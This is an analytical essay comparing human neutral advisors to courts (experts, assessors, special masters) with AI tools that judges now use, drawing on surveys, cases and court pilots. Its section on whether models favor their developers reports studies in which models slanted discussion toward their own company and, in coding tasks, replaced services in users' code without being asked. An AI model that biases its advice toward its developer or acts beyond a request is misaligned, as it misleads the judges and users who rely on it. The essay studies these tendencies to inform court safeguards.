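# Court-appointed experts, assessors and special masters: what their record shows about AI advisors to judges and regulators

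## Neutral advisors to courts, and AI systems in a similar role

A neutral advisor advises a judge on a case without working for either side. Courts use neutral advisors when a dispute depends on something judges do not know, such as whether a chemical caused an illness or how a piece of software works. The advice can determine the outcome, so courts have set rules on who may give it, who pays for it, who may hear it and who may challenge it.

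Judges and regulators now also take advice from software. An AI advisor is a system whose score, recommendation, summary or draft they use to make a decision. Several of the existing rules for advisors rely on the advisor being a person, so they may not work as well for software.

### Four human roles

Courts use neutral advisors in four main roles, which differ in whether the parties see the advice, whether they can question the advisor, and how much of the decision the judge hands over.

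| Role | Task | Do the parties see the advice? | Can they question the advisor? | How much does the judge hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Sits with the judge and advises on technical matters | Written reports, yes; conversation with the judge, usually not | Usually not | Nothing, formally |
| Court-appointed expert | Reports to the court and can testify | Yes | Yes, under cross-examination | Nothing; the opinion is evidence |
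| Special master | Finds facts, rules on disputes before trial or supervises compliance | Yes | Not as a witness, but they can object to the master's report | A defined part of the case, which the judge can review |
| Technical advisor | Explains technical matters to the judge in private | Usually not | No | Nothing, formally |

Assessors are mainly an English institution. Judges there have long sat with experienced mariners in ship-collision cases. US federal courts use special masters, court-appointed experts and technical advisors. In *Counsel Courts Keep*, Hartman and Krevans (2013) compared these three roles in patent litigation and pointed out that the rules become more detailed as the judge delegates more. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who appoints a special master must issue an order setting the master's duties, pay, private contacts and standard of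 review. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, on court-appointed experts, has only a handful of requirements. No federal rule covers technical advisors, even though the parties are less likely to see their advice than advice from special masters or court-appointed experts.

Appeals courts have set some limits on technical advisors. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the technical advisor as a "sounding board for the judge" who helps the judge follow the jargon and theory in the testimony. The advisor may not look for facts outside the record. A judge also may not appoint an advisor to explain the law, because deciding the law is the judge's job.

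The court-appointed expert is the only one of the three whom both sides can cross-examine, and judges have treated that as a reason to prefer the role. In 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a trial judge's decision to send a dispute between the Justice Department and Microsoft to a special master. The court remarked that if the technology was the difficulty, an expert appointed under Rule 706 would have been a far more apt choice than the "deputization of a vice-judge". But an advisor's title does not always match the role. In a California case that reached the Ninth Circuit in 2000, the trial judge had announced a court-appointed expert, who then never testified and served as a technical advisor instead. The appeals court allowed this arrangement.

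All four roles fit poorly with common-law practice, in which the parties normally bring the evidence. In the Macfadyen Lecture (Judiciary NI, 2024), Northern Ireland's Lady Chief Justice described expert witnesses as an exception to the rule that witnesses report only what they themselves perceived. The parties control that exception, since each side instructs its own expert. This arrangement reflects an expectation, stated in Brookings' *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation*, that with limited exceptions judges should not take advice the parties have had no chance to contest. In civil-law countries such as France and the Netherlands, the judge directs more of the fact-finding and normally appoints the expert, so neutral experts, who are rare in American courts, are ordinary there. The Netherlands has a national register of judicial experts (Keijser, *Judicial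 experts using AI*).

### Why American judges seldom appoint experts

The best evidence on how rarely judges appoint experts comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Its report *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) examined why judges made so little use of Rule 706. Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal district judges, who preside over trials, and 431 replied. Eighty-six of them, or 20%, had appointed an expert at least once, and just over half of those had done so only once. The judges ticked ranges instead of giving exact counts, so Cecil and Willging used the midpoint of each range to estimate a total of about 225 appointments. A search of published decisions at the time found only 58 that mentioned the rule, because cases that settle seldom produce an opinion.

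The researchers then interviewed 68 of the appointing judges by telephone, for about half an hour each, and also spoke to some judges who had never made an appointment. The questionnaire dates from around January 1988, so the figures describe practice nearly forty years ago.

Judges most often appointed doctors (24 cases), mostly in injury claims, followed by engineers (15), mostly in patent and trade-secret disputes, and accountants (12). Of the 45 judges who had appointed an expert once, 27 described cases in which both sides already had experts, who often contradicted each other on nearly everything. Another 13 described cases in which at least one party had no expert, typically because it could not pay for one.

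One judge had to decide whether a school for children with multiple handicaps could be built on a site that might lie on a seismic fault. Distinguished experts on both sides "had become advocates". The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their claim, but the defendants had denied them access for the tests that might have proved it. The judge was unwilling to let the burden of proof settle a question of children's safety, so after the trial had ended, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the school went ahead.

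Of the 385 judges who answered a second question, 87% thought appointed experts likely to help in at least some kinds of case, so Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so infrequent. Judges could give more than one reason. Fifty called an appointment an extraordinary step, suited to unusual cases. The cases they had in mind were scarce. Judges most often named patent disputes, which made up only 96 of the 9,263 civil cases that ended during or after trial in the year to June 1990. Thirty-nine judges cited respect for the adversarial system, and one of them said that if a lawyer fails to explain the basis of a case, "that's his problem." The 39 included 13 of the 18 judges who had never appointed an expert.

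The remaining reasons were practical. Fourteen judges mentioned the difficulty of finding a suitable neutral person, and fourteen the difficulty of paying one. Thirteen said that judges tend to discover the need too late, and eleven that many judges do not know the procedure. The judge, rather than the parties, had first suggested the appointment in 54 of 61 cases. Most of the 81 judges were explaining the conduct of other judges, so these counts reflect informed opinion about causes, but the reasons are consistent with one another. Appointing a neutral expert takes effort from the judge, costs the parties money, and openly admits that the ordinary process has failed. Judges rarely appointed experts, although those they did appoint strongly influenced outcomes.

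### AI advisors in use in late 2026

Software removes most of those obstacles. A judge can consult an AI tool the night before ruling without holding a hearing, ordering the parties to pay a fee or finding a willing professor.

American courts have used risk assessment tools longer than any other kind of AI advisor. These tools use statistics to score how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes their use in bail hearings and sentencing, with COMPAS as the best-known example. Research and drafting assistants built on large language models are newer and have spread quickly.

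Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, give the firmest figures on those assistants. In December 2025 they surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who answered, more than 60% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any. The most common use was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Judges preferred tools built into legal research services such as Westlaw to general chatbots.

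The share of judges who had used an AI tool in 2025 was three times the share who, in the late 1980s, had ever appointed an expert. The two figures measure different things, because legal research is not part of an expert's job, but they still show how much lower the threshold is for using an AI tool than for appointing an expert. Supervision was also limited. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and 45.5% said their court administration had provided no training.

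Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges replied, that only six of those who did were from the appeals courts, and that judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to answer. The survey is also a year old. Higher reported figures need careful interpretation. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covered a National Center for State Courts report in which every participating judge used generative AI, but the participants were known early adopters.

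Some courts have gone further and bought a tool for their judges. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a system that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reported in March that about six civil judges had access. A later CalMatters investigation, carried by LAist as *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, put the contract's value at roughly $314,000. The court's executive officer said that six judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges issue before a hearing. A court spokesperson said that the testing covers only motions that judges have already decided, and that real deployment is months or years away. But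 the contract permits tests on live cases, and it also covers criminal motions to exclude evidence and to reopen a conviction.

Neighboring Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement for seven of the court's staff attorneys to try the tool, mainly for research memos. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether the plaintiffs knew. Both courts' policies require judges and staff to disclose the use of generative AI only when it has written an entire document.

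On the three features that separate the human roles, Learned Hand is most like a technical advisor. The parties do not normally see its memo, they cannot question it, and the judge formally delegates nothing to it. But it also works on the law, which technical advisors may not do under *Reilly*. The Los Angeles court instead says it holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys.

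Outside the United States, some courts have embraced AI and others have refused it. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* describes China's "smart courts" as the most comprehensive system, with software that reviews files, finds precedents, drafts decisions in simple cases and flags procedural errors, though a human judge still decides. The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA, 2025) reports that the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice documented 125 AI tools in European judicial systems, but the count does not measure how heavily judges rely on them. In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* describes AI use in the state's courts as early and very limited.

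The best-reasoned rejection of AI decision support comes from France, where an assessment of possible uses in the courts found no form of it acceptable (*La transformation numérique de la justice*, 2025). A language model trained on published judgments has no access to the hearings or the exchanges between the parties that led to them. It may also give too much weight to routine lower-court rulings, because there are so many of them, and too little to the rarer leading judgments that carry more authority. Better models may ease the second problem but not the first, because the training data leave out that information.

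### The "judicial expert" proposal

Most guidance for courts on AI consists of charters and principles, which give judges little practical direction. Legal scholars at KU Leuven in Belgium have suggested drawing on the existing rules for judicial experts. They argue that when a judge relies on an AI system as judges rely on an expert, the law should treat the system as a judicial expert and hold it to the same duties, or stricter ones. Their colleague Hendrickx (2024), in *Rethinking the judicial duty to state reasons in the age of automation*, asks whether judges who use such systems should have to give the parties fuller reasons.

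The proposal is attractive because it depends on what the system does in the case, whatever the court calls it. A Dutch case from 2024 illustrates the gap it would close. Neighbors disputed a roof extension that allegedly shaded solar panels, and the judge needed to know how long such panels last. According to the University of Groningen, the judge took the figure from ChatGPT, said so in the judgment, and consulted no expert. If a human expert had supplied the figure under a rule like Rule 706, the parties would have received the finding and could have asked where it came from.

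The proposal fits other uses less well. For legal research, the most common of them, the law clerk is a closer comparison. Dissenting in the California case of 2000, Judge A. Wallace Tashima explained why courts tolerate private advice from clerks but should worry about it from technical advisors. He reasoned that judges share their clerks' training and have more experience, so they can filter out bad advice, but on technical matters they know less than the person advising them. The same distinction applies to AI. A judge can look up a case that a research tool cites but has little means of checking a reoffending score or an engineering estimate, so an expert's duties would matter more there. It is harder to find out when a judge has come to depend on AI advice that the judge can't check, because dependence leaves few traces and rules like those in Los Angeles don't require disclosure of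 most AI use.

Some of an expert's duties also depend on the expert being human. Before taking an appointment, a special master must file an affidavit disclosing any ground for disqualification. In *TechSearch v. Intel*, a patent case that reached the Federal Circuit in 2002, the trial judge had the technical advisor swear to stay within the limits of his role and certify afterwards that he had. A model can produce the words of an oath, but it cannot be prosecuted for perjury. Someone at the vendor or the court would have to sign instead, and that person could vouch only for what testing had shown.

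A model also has no career that poor work could damage. The judges in the 1993 study found their experts largely through personal and professional contacts, so experts who did poor work risked their standing with the people who had recommended them. The company behind a model does have a reputation to protect, but it also has a product to sell. Shlomo Klapper, founder of the company Learned Hand, proposed that Riverside start with one common civil motion and then "expand quickly once we earn our stripes".

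The third difference is scale, which can spread an AI advisor's errors but also allows more testing. A doctor who misreads an X-ray misleads one court in one case. Klapper wants every judge and staff attorney to have an AI clerk, and if they all had the same one, a flaw in it would recur wherever the same question came up. Approval by a central office might not catch the flaw. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that in New York's state courts, such approval means that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. But a court can run a model on a thousand old cases before relying on it in a new one, which nobody could ask of a human expert. Klapper makes this argument for his own product, conceding that it may be biased but insisting that its bias, unlike a person's, can be tested. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published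 the results when CalMatters reported on the pilots.

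## Choosing the advisor and objecting to the choice

Rule 706 gives a US federal judge wide freedom in choosing a court-appointed expert. The judge may order the parties to explain why the court should not appoint one, and may ask them for names, but does not have to do either. The judge can pick someone both sides accept or someone neither has suggested, as long as the person agrees to serve. Appointing a technical advisor involves even fewer formalities. In *Reilly*, the trial judge appointed one without telling the parties (Reisinger, 1998, *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*). The appeals court accepted this because the advisor would give no evidence, but added that appointing an expert who was going to testify in this way would have been improper.

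In 41 of 66 appointments that Cecil and Willging examined, the judge chose an expert without any suggestion from the parties, and in 29 of those the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. A former colleague can quickly tell a judge who is competent, but it takes longer to find out whether the expert has ties to a party or has already taken a side. Two federal courts had to do a great deal of this checking in the 1990s.

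### The two breast implant panels

Women with silicone gel breast implants sued the manufacturers, claiming that the silicone caused immune and connective tissue diseases. Two judges appointed panels of scientists to assess the evidence. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), written for the Federal Judicial Center, compares the panels.

| | Oregon panel | National panel |
|---|---|---|
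| Judge | Robert Jones | Sam Pointer |
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Role of the scientists | Four technical advisors | Four court-appointed experts under Rule 706 |
| Task | Help the judge decide whether to admit the plaintiffs' scientific testimony | Write a report, then give videotaped testimony for trials around the country |
| Who ran the search | One special master | A selection panel of six |
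| Time from start to finish | About four months | Three years |
| Cost | About $76,000, paid by the parties | About $1 million, mostly public money, plus over $1 million from the parties for the experts' lawyers |

Judge Jones gave the Oregon search to his first cousin, Richard Jones, a biochemist and former acting president of the state's health sciences university. The judge first confirmed that his cousin had never been in contact with the parties or taken a position on implants, and the lawyers did not object.

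Richard Jones started with about 75 names and cut them to 31. Most of the people he called were interested but too busy. Many immunologists and toxicologists had done research or consulting for the manufacturers. A prominent Oregon rheumatologist had written in the local newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most of the state's other rheumatologists had endorsed the article. That ruled them out, so the court had to go to Seattle for a rheumatologist. The first choice in epidemiology had reviewed silicone studies for a course taught by one of the plaintiffs' lawyers and developed a research proposal on silicone exposure. He withdrew after the two federal health agencies that had supported the research discouraged him from serving. No suitable toxicologist was available, so the judge appointed a biochemist.

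The parties had almost no part in choosing the advisors. Lawyers on both sides complained that they knew little about the advisors beyond their résumés. Judge Jones said he had limited contact to protect the advisors' independence.

The national panel came about because the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one, partly for fear that a series of local panels would overstretch their resources. A New York judge had already set up a selection panel of a law professor, a mathematician and a physicist with a law degree. Judge Pointer took it over and added three doctors, including Richard Jones.

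The New York judge had worked with all three of his choices. The selection panel also relied on personal contacts, but followed them much further, until some finalists were three or more steps removed from the first person it had called. It gave great weight to names suggested by people with different views on the litigation. Over six months, its members spoke with hundreds of scientists and spent more than 100 hours searching databases for candidates' publications, past testimony and financial assets. To meet a similar standard themselves, the members and their immediate families sold their shares in the twenty or so companies involved and paid the capital gains tax.

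The people who knew most about implants had usually taken a position on them. The selection panel therefore excluded anyone who had studied the effects of implants or testified about them at congressional hearings, and looked for scientists in neighboring fields. One expert it chose knew the research on breast cancer but had not reviewed the studies on implants. Experts chosen this way need time to learn the subject. Some candidates are also hard to classify as neutral or not. Betty Diamond, an immunologist, had served on a committee that reviewed a statement by the American College of Rheumatology denying any demonstrable risk. The committee had proposed adding that more information could be expected on some diseases. The selection panel decided this was a neutral position and nominated her.

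### The screening questionnaire

The selection panel modeled its conflict form on one used by the National Academy of Sciences. The form distinguished bias, meaning a commitment to a point of view, from conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that could impair a person's objectivity. Its fourteen questions covered investments, research funding, consulting, public statements, past work as an expert witness, and friends or relatives involved in the litigation. Several questions also covered the candidate's household, and a few covered their university department. Two covered ties to companies that were not parties but had a stake in the outcome.

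Candidates had to answer questions about conflicts in writing and sign their answers, which proved more useful than asking by telephone. One candidate reported no conflicts on the phone, then declined to sign and disclosed that he had testified for a defendant six months earlier for a five-figure fee. Screening took about half of the selection panel's time. All four scientists who eventually served had turned the job down at least once.

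Even this process missed some financial ties to the manufacturers. Lawyers questioned the experts under oath in February 1999, after the experts had delivered their report. Following up a lead from one of the sessions, the plaintiffs' lawyers found that a panel member had asked a manufacturer for money to support a professional conference unrelated to implants. During screening, the member had disclosed $5,000 from one defendant but not $500 from another. The member had also received $750 for attending a half-day conference. A statistician on the member's team was doing work funded by a manufacturer's foreign subsidiary. Nobody had screened the statistician, and the subsidiary was not on the experts' list of companies.

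The plaintiffs asked Judge Pointer to dismiss all four experts and withdraw their report. He refused the day before the videotaped testimony was due to begin. He found that the contacts had not affected the member's work. Pointer had deliberately barred only contacts about implants, because the experts had other professional work. Most of the contacts in question came after the report was public. The form told experts to report any changes to the selection panel, but the panel had since dissolved.

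The plaintiffs also argued that industry funding had biased researchers so widely that a search for neutral scientists was pointless. Judge Pointer replied that this view would have excluded many of the academics best qualified to help. But he allowed the parties to question the member, because he thought the facts created an arguable appearance of bias, though not actual bias, and because Rule 706 gives the parties a right to cross-examine. The member had threatened to resign if anyone raised the subject, but eventually answered all the questions.

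Neither panel found reliable evidence that implants cause these diseases, and Hooper and colleagues report that later reviews by independent scientists agreed. A four-month process run by the judge's cousin had therefore reached much the same answer as a three-year national one. This was only one scientific question, so the agreement does not prove that careful screening makes no difference to accuracy. The clearer benefit of the national process was that it could withstand a challenge. When the plaintiffs attacked the member, Judge Pointer had a signed form showing that the larger payment had not been secret. The Oregon cases settled before any appeals court could examine how Judge Jones had chosen his advisors.

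### What happens when an objection succeeds

An objection disrupts a case least if it comes before the advisor has started work. In 2012 Judge Richard Posner, hearing a patent dispute between Apple and Motorola, asked the companies to agree on a neutral damages expert. They could not, so he nominated the economist Gregory Sidak. *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) recounts that Apple objected three days later, pointing out that Sidak had taken public positions on a licensing question in the case and had written articles with Motorola's expert. Judge Posner said he was confident that Sidak would be unbiased but thought it better to find someone else. He then ordered the two sides' experts to nominate candidates together, and warned that if they failed he would question them and the lawyers in court about why.

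That produced a replacement expert, but too late. The replacement never filed a report because Judge Posner excluded both sides' testimony on damages and dismissed the case. In a later patent case, Posner nominated Sidak early, nobody objected, and Sidak wrote a 120-page report. Sidak concludes that judges should appoint experts before the parties have settled on their theories. He has an interest in the argument because Apple objected to him, but the two cases support it.

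Asking the parties for lists does not always prevent a dispute. When New York State challenged Kraft's purchase of Nabisco, the judge asked each side to list acceptable experts and picked the economist Alfred Kahn from the state's list, but the state still objected. The judge kept Kahn, found his testimony credible and ruled for Kraft.

Courts have also made it fairly hard to remove assessors. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal heard such an objection in *Porto Seguro Companhia de Seguros Gerais v. Belcan S.A.* (1996), a case about a collision between two ships on the St. Lawrence Seaway. The trial judge had sat with a ship's captain and a naval architect. An insurer that had sued over damaged cargo complained that both had worked in the previous ten years as consultants or expert witnesses for the other side's law firm. The naval architect had also worked for one of the companies being sued,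 more than fifteen years earlier. The court held that these facts gave no reasonable ground to fear bias. Justice Mark MacGuigan, who dissented on other points, agreed on this one. He noted that one assessor had worked for both sides' lawyers, and that the insurer, which had the burden of proof, had shown nothing about what the architect's job for the company involved.

The most expensive successful challenge came from South Africa, where assessors in criminal trials have more power than English assessors. They vote on the facts, and two of them can outvote the judge. In the Delmas treason trial, prosecutors accused opponents of apartheid of plotting to overthrow the government through the United Democratic Front (UDF), a coalition of anti-apartheid groups. Judge Kees van Dijkhorst appointed two assessors after both told him they had no relationship with the UDF. Seventeen months into the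 trial, one of them, the law professor Willem Joubert, mentioned during a tea break that he had signed a declaration in the UDF's million-signature campaign, which the prosecution had made part of its case.

The judge removed Joubert the next morning without hearing either side, and continued the trial with the other assessor. He relied on a law that let a trial continue if an assessor became "unable to act". According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Judge's Power Questioned*, the judge later acknowledged sharp political differences with Joubert, who he thought had sided entirely with the defense.

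In *S v Malindi and Others* (1989), the Supreme Court of South Africa held that the law on continuing a trial without an assessor applied when the assessor was physically or mentally unable to do the job, not when the assessor might be biased. Possible bias had to be dealt with in open court, where the parties could speak, and removing an assessor for it would normally mean a new trial. The court set aside the convictions and sentences because the rest of the trial, after the assessor's removal, had taken place before an improperly constituted court. The trial had lasted about three years and was believed to be the longest in the country's history. In *Mncwengi & others v The State* (2019), the Supreme Court of Appeal set aside other convictions because a trial had wrongly continued without an assessor.

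### Who chooses an AI advisor

Courts buy AI advisors, as the Los Angeles and Riverside courts did with Learned Hand. No judge issues an order naming the tool as an advisor in a particular case, so a party has no obvious moment to object. Because the two courts' disclosure rules are narrow, a party may not even know that the tool is being used.

The court also makes only part of the choice. Learned Hand runs on other companies' models, so a court that checks only the vendor for conflicts misses those companies. Screening for the national breast implant panel had the same gap, because it covered the experts but not the statistician who worked for one of them.

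A claim in Los Angeles against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could therefore come before a judge whose research tool depends partly on the defendant. When Oracle sued Google over mobile software, the parties' damages estimates ranged from nothing to $6.1 billion, and the judge appointed an independent economist under Rule 706. Nobody would have accepted a Google employee for that job. The objection to a Google model is less obvious, since a model has no salary or shares to protect. That objection depends on whether models favor the companies that make them.

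### Whether models favor their developers

The largest test so far, *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), found that some models favor the company that made them. It gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories that each reflected badly on one of those companies. Each model was asked to discuss the stories, using 25 differently worded prompts, and its answers were scored for how favorable they were. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which prevents them from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable to their own company than to the others. The test found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

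The effect was moderate. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favoritism and 1 means that a model always defends its own company and always condemns the others. Finke and Casper argue that this score understates the problem, because a model anywhere near 1 would be too obviously biased to use. They also found that the pattern shows up only in statistical comparisons across many answers, so a judge who read a single memo would have little chance of noticing it.

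Some of Finke and Casper's examples resemble questions that come before regulators. They showed a DeepSeek model an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, described the allegation as an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits over copyrighted data. A human expert could reasonably give that answer. But they chose this example because it was unusually favorable to the model's developer, so it is not typical.

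Other work suggests that the bias depends on the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied the AI company name attached to the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimates when the name was OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when the name was Google, a bias against its own developer. These results do not contradict the larger test, because a forecast is a narrower task than a discussion of a scandal. But they mean a court could not assume a bias from the developer's name alone.

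The preference may also depend on what the model has been told about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this by adding one line to a model's instructions saying, truthfully or not, which model it was. The models preferred the company associated with the identity they were given. When that identity was fictional, they preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained them. A vendor that presents a developer's model under its own brand might therefore weaken the model's preference for the developer and create one for the vendor, though this would need to be tested on legal work.

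Models can also show favoritism when a question is not about their developer. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models writing code often chose services from particular providers, such as Google's speech recognition, and rarely used popular alternatives. Sometimes they replaced the service in a user's existing code without being asked. Checking who owns a model would not reveal a similar preference for one of the litigants.

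### What a party could object to

The standards that courts apply to people would settle some of these cases. The national selection panel told candidates that any past association or financial relationship with a defendant would make them unsuitable. By that standard, a court should not use a defendant's own model to advise on the claim against it, even if the model tests well. A developer that competes with a litigant, or has invested in one, raises the same concern as the companies in the questionnaire that were not parties but had a stake in the outcome. A developer that only sells its model to one side's law firm is closer to the Canadian assessors, who were not removed for their past work for a firm.

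The questionnaire's first example of bias was an expert who has to review their own work. This is easy to check with human experts, but with AI it could happen by accident if a party's lawyers draft a brief with a model and the judge then uses the same model to assess it.

Testing a model can serve some of the purpose that the signed form served for scientists. Public assurances are a poor substitute, as was the candidate's answer on the telephone. Finke and Casper point out that xAI describes Grok as truth-seeking and that OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to steer users toward an agenda, yet both companies' models favored their makers. A court could run a similar test with documents from its own cases, changing only the names of the parties, and would have to repeat it when the vendor changed the underlying model. The contract would also have to specify who at the court receives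 notice of such changes, or the court would repeat the mistake of telling experts to report to a panel that no longer existed.

Replacing a model is much easier than replacing a scientist. The court can put the same question to another developer's model the same day, whereas the national selection panel needed six months of telephone calls. But there are far fewer developers than scientists, and many of them compete. In a case against one AI company, the obvious substitute may come from a rival that would benefit if the company lost. Comparing answers from several models would help to expose a bias, unless they all shared it.

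A late objection would be harder to deal with. If the judge had already read the tool's memo, switching off the tool would not be enough, and the court might have to give the motion to a judge who had not read it. A party that learned of a conflict after the ruling could not show that the conflicted model had played any part in the ruling unless the court had recorded which model produced each memo.

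## Pay, repeat work and drift towards one side

Checks at appointment catch the ties an advisor already has, but an advisor who starts out neutral can later drift towards the interests of whoever pays, selects or surrounds them. This is usually called capture. Human advisors face this pressure from the fee, the hope of another appointment, and years of immersion in one side's cause. The evidence on how the hiring side affects experts comes from experiments, the evidence on repeat work from surveys, and the evidence on immersion from individual cases.

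### Paying a court-appointed expert

Rule 706 provides public money for experts only in criminal cases and in cases where the government takes private land and owes compensation. In other civil cases, the parties pay in the shares and at the times the judge orders, and the loser normally reimburses the winner at the end.

Most of the judges whom Cecil and Willging interviewed split the fee between the parties. One judge called it "a bitter pill" for a party to pay for testimony that harms its case. When some parties refused to pay, the judge had to hold a hearing and, in several cases, issue an injunction. In one case, a litigant who had no money and no lawyer said he was too ill to be questioned under oath. The other side asked for an independent medical examination, then resisted paying for some time after the court's expert confirmed that he was.

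Several judges were so worried about leaving an expert unpaid that they would appoint one only if the parties agreed. Ten of the nineteen judges who wanted changes to Rule 706 asked for clearer rules on payment.

Late payment can also affect neutrality, because an expert who must wait until the end of the case to be paid has a reason to prefer the party more able to pay. A judge can avoid this by ordering the parties to pay in advance and deciding later how to split the final cost between them. In several long cases the parties paid regularly into an account, and the court paid the expert from it. Other judges let the expert bill the parties directly, so the expert had to collect money from the people whose claims they were assessing.

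The problem is worse when one party is poor. Suppose a poor prisoner sues a state over medical care, and the judge orders the loser to pay the expert. The expert will be paid only if the prisoner wins, because the prisoner cannot afford the fee. Rules of professional conduct in most of the United States forbid lawyers to offer expert witnesses a fee that depends on the result. The *Manual for Complex Litigation*, a handbook for federal judges, warned judges against creating such a fee by accident.

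The judge can remove the dependence by making the richer party pay the whole fee in advance. Many judges were unwilling to do that and said they would decide the case on the evidence they had. Cecil and Willging found only six appointments in cases with a poor party. In one of them, a prisoner complained about the treatment of a broken bone, and the only medical evidence came from the prison doctor who had treated it. The court's expert found the care had fallen below professional standards. Cecil and Willging suspected that in many more cases the judge appointed nobody because there was no fair way to pay the expert.

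These interviews are good evidence that payment is awkward and discourages appointments, but they cannot show whether the fee changed any expert's opinion. Testing that would require giving the same case to experts who differ only in who hired them.

### The same files, scored for different sides

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists would favor the side they thought had hired them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, experienced practitioners agreed to do some paid consulting in return for a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. All reviewed the files of the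 same four offenders.

The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments, the PCL-R, which rates psychopathic traits, and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. The bias was stronger on the PCL-R, which is less standardized and leaves a good deal to the assessor's judgment.

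All the experts were paid and only the supposed client differed, so payment alone cannot explain the gap. Any of three things could have produced the gap: a feeling of being on a team, selective attention to helpful evidence, or the hope of more work from the same client. The experiment compared the two opposing sides, so it does not show how an expert hired by a court would have scored the files.

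A German experiment added that group. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a deliberately ambiguous file on suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant received a letter from the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100, and chose the evidence they found most compelling. The researchers scored that evidence from −1 (all favoring the defense) to +1 (all favoring the alleged victim).

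The groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but their choice of evidence did. Participants hired by the defense scored 0.19 lower on this measure than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Those hired by the court fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group, so the result is compatible with court appointment protecting neutrality but doesn't establish it. Participants hired by the court also found the case harder than those hired by the defense did, perhaps because their letter set out both sides of the evidence.

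The researchers had hoped that a structured method would reduce the bias. Half the participants listed the evidence in a table and marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations: that the abuse happened, that the child was lying, or that someone had influenced the child's account. The method made no significant difference. Earlier attempts to produce the bias in the laboratory had also given mixed results. One team got participants to favor the side that hired them, but another failed with the same case materials. Being hired by one side can clearly affect an expert's judgment, but the size of the effect varies with the task and perhaps with the legal system.

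Some of the partisanship that courts see may exist before anyone hires the expert. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would work for the prosecution, the defense or the court in death penalty cases. About two-thirds would work for any of the three, and a fifth would work for none. Another 9% would work for the defense, or for the defense and the court, but not for the prosecution, and this group was the most opposed to the death penalty. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. The psychologists who refused all such work opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for all three. Even a court that pays its expert from public funds has to choose from the people willing to serve.

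### Working for the same court again

Experts appointed by the American judges in the 1993 study had little reason to hope for repeat work, since only four of the judges had appointed an expert in ten or more cases. German judges appoint experts routinely, and writing reports can be a large part of an expert's income.

*Begutachtungsmedizin in Deutschland am Beispiel Bayern* (Jordan 2016), a dissertation supervised by the Munich physician Ursula Gresser, surveyed medical and psychological experts in Bavaria. Jordan asked whether a court commissioning a report had ever signaled a desired direction for the findings. About a quarter said yes, though only three of the 219 who answered said it happened often. *Untersuchung zum Einfluss unterschiedlicher gesetzlicher Regelungen für medizinische Gutachter auf das Gutachterwesen* (Kassab 2017) put the same question to medical experts in Austria,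 which has a separate law on certifying court experts.

| Profession | Bavaria, 2013 | Austria, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 18 of 40 (45%) | Not surveyed |
| Psychiatrists | 14 of 50 (28%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Other doctors | 15 of 81 (19%) | 29 of 376 (8%) |
| Dentists | 7 of 48 (15%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| All | 54 of 219 (25%) | 38 of 456 (8%) |

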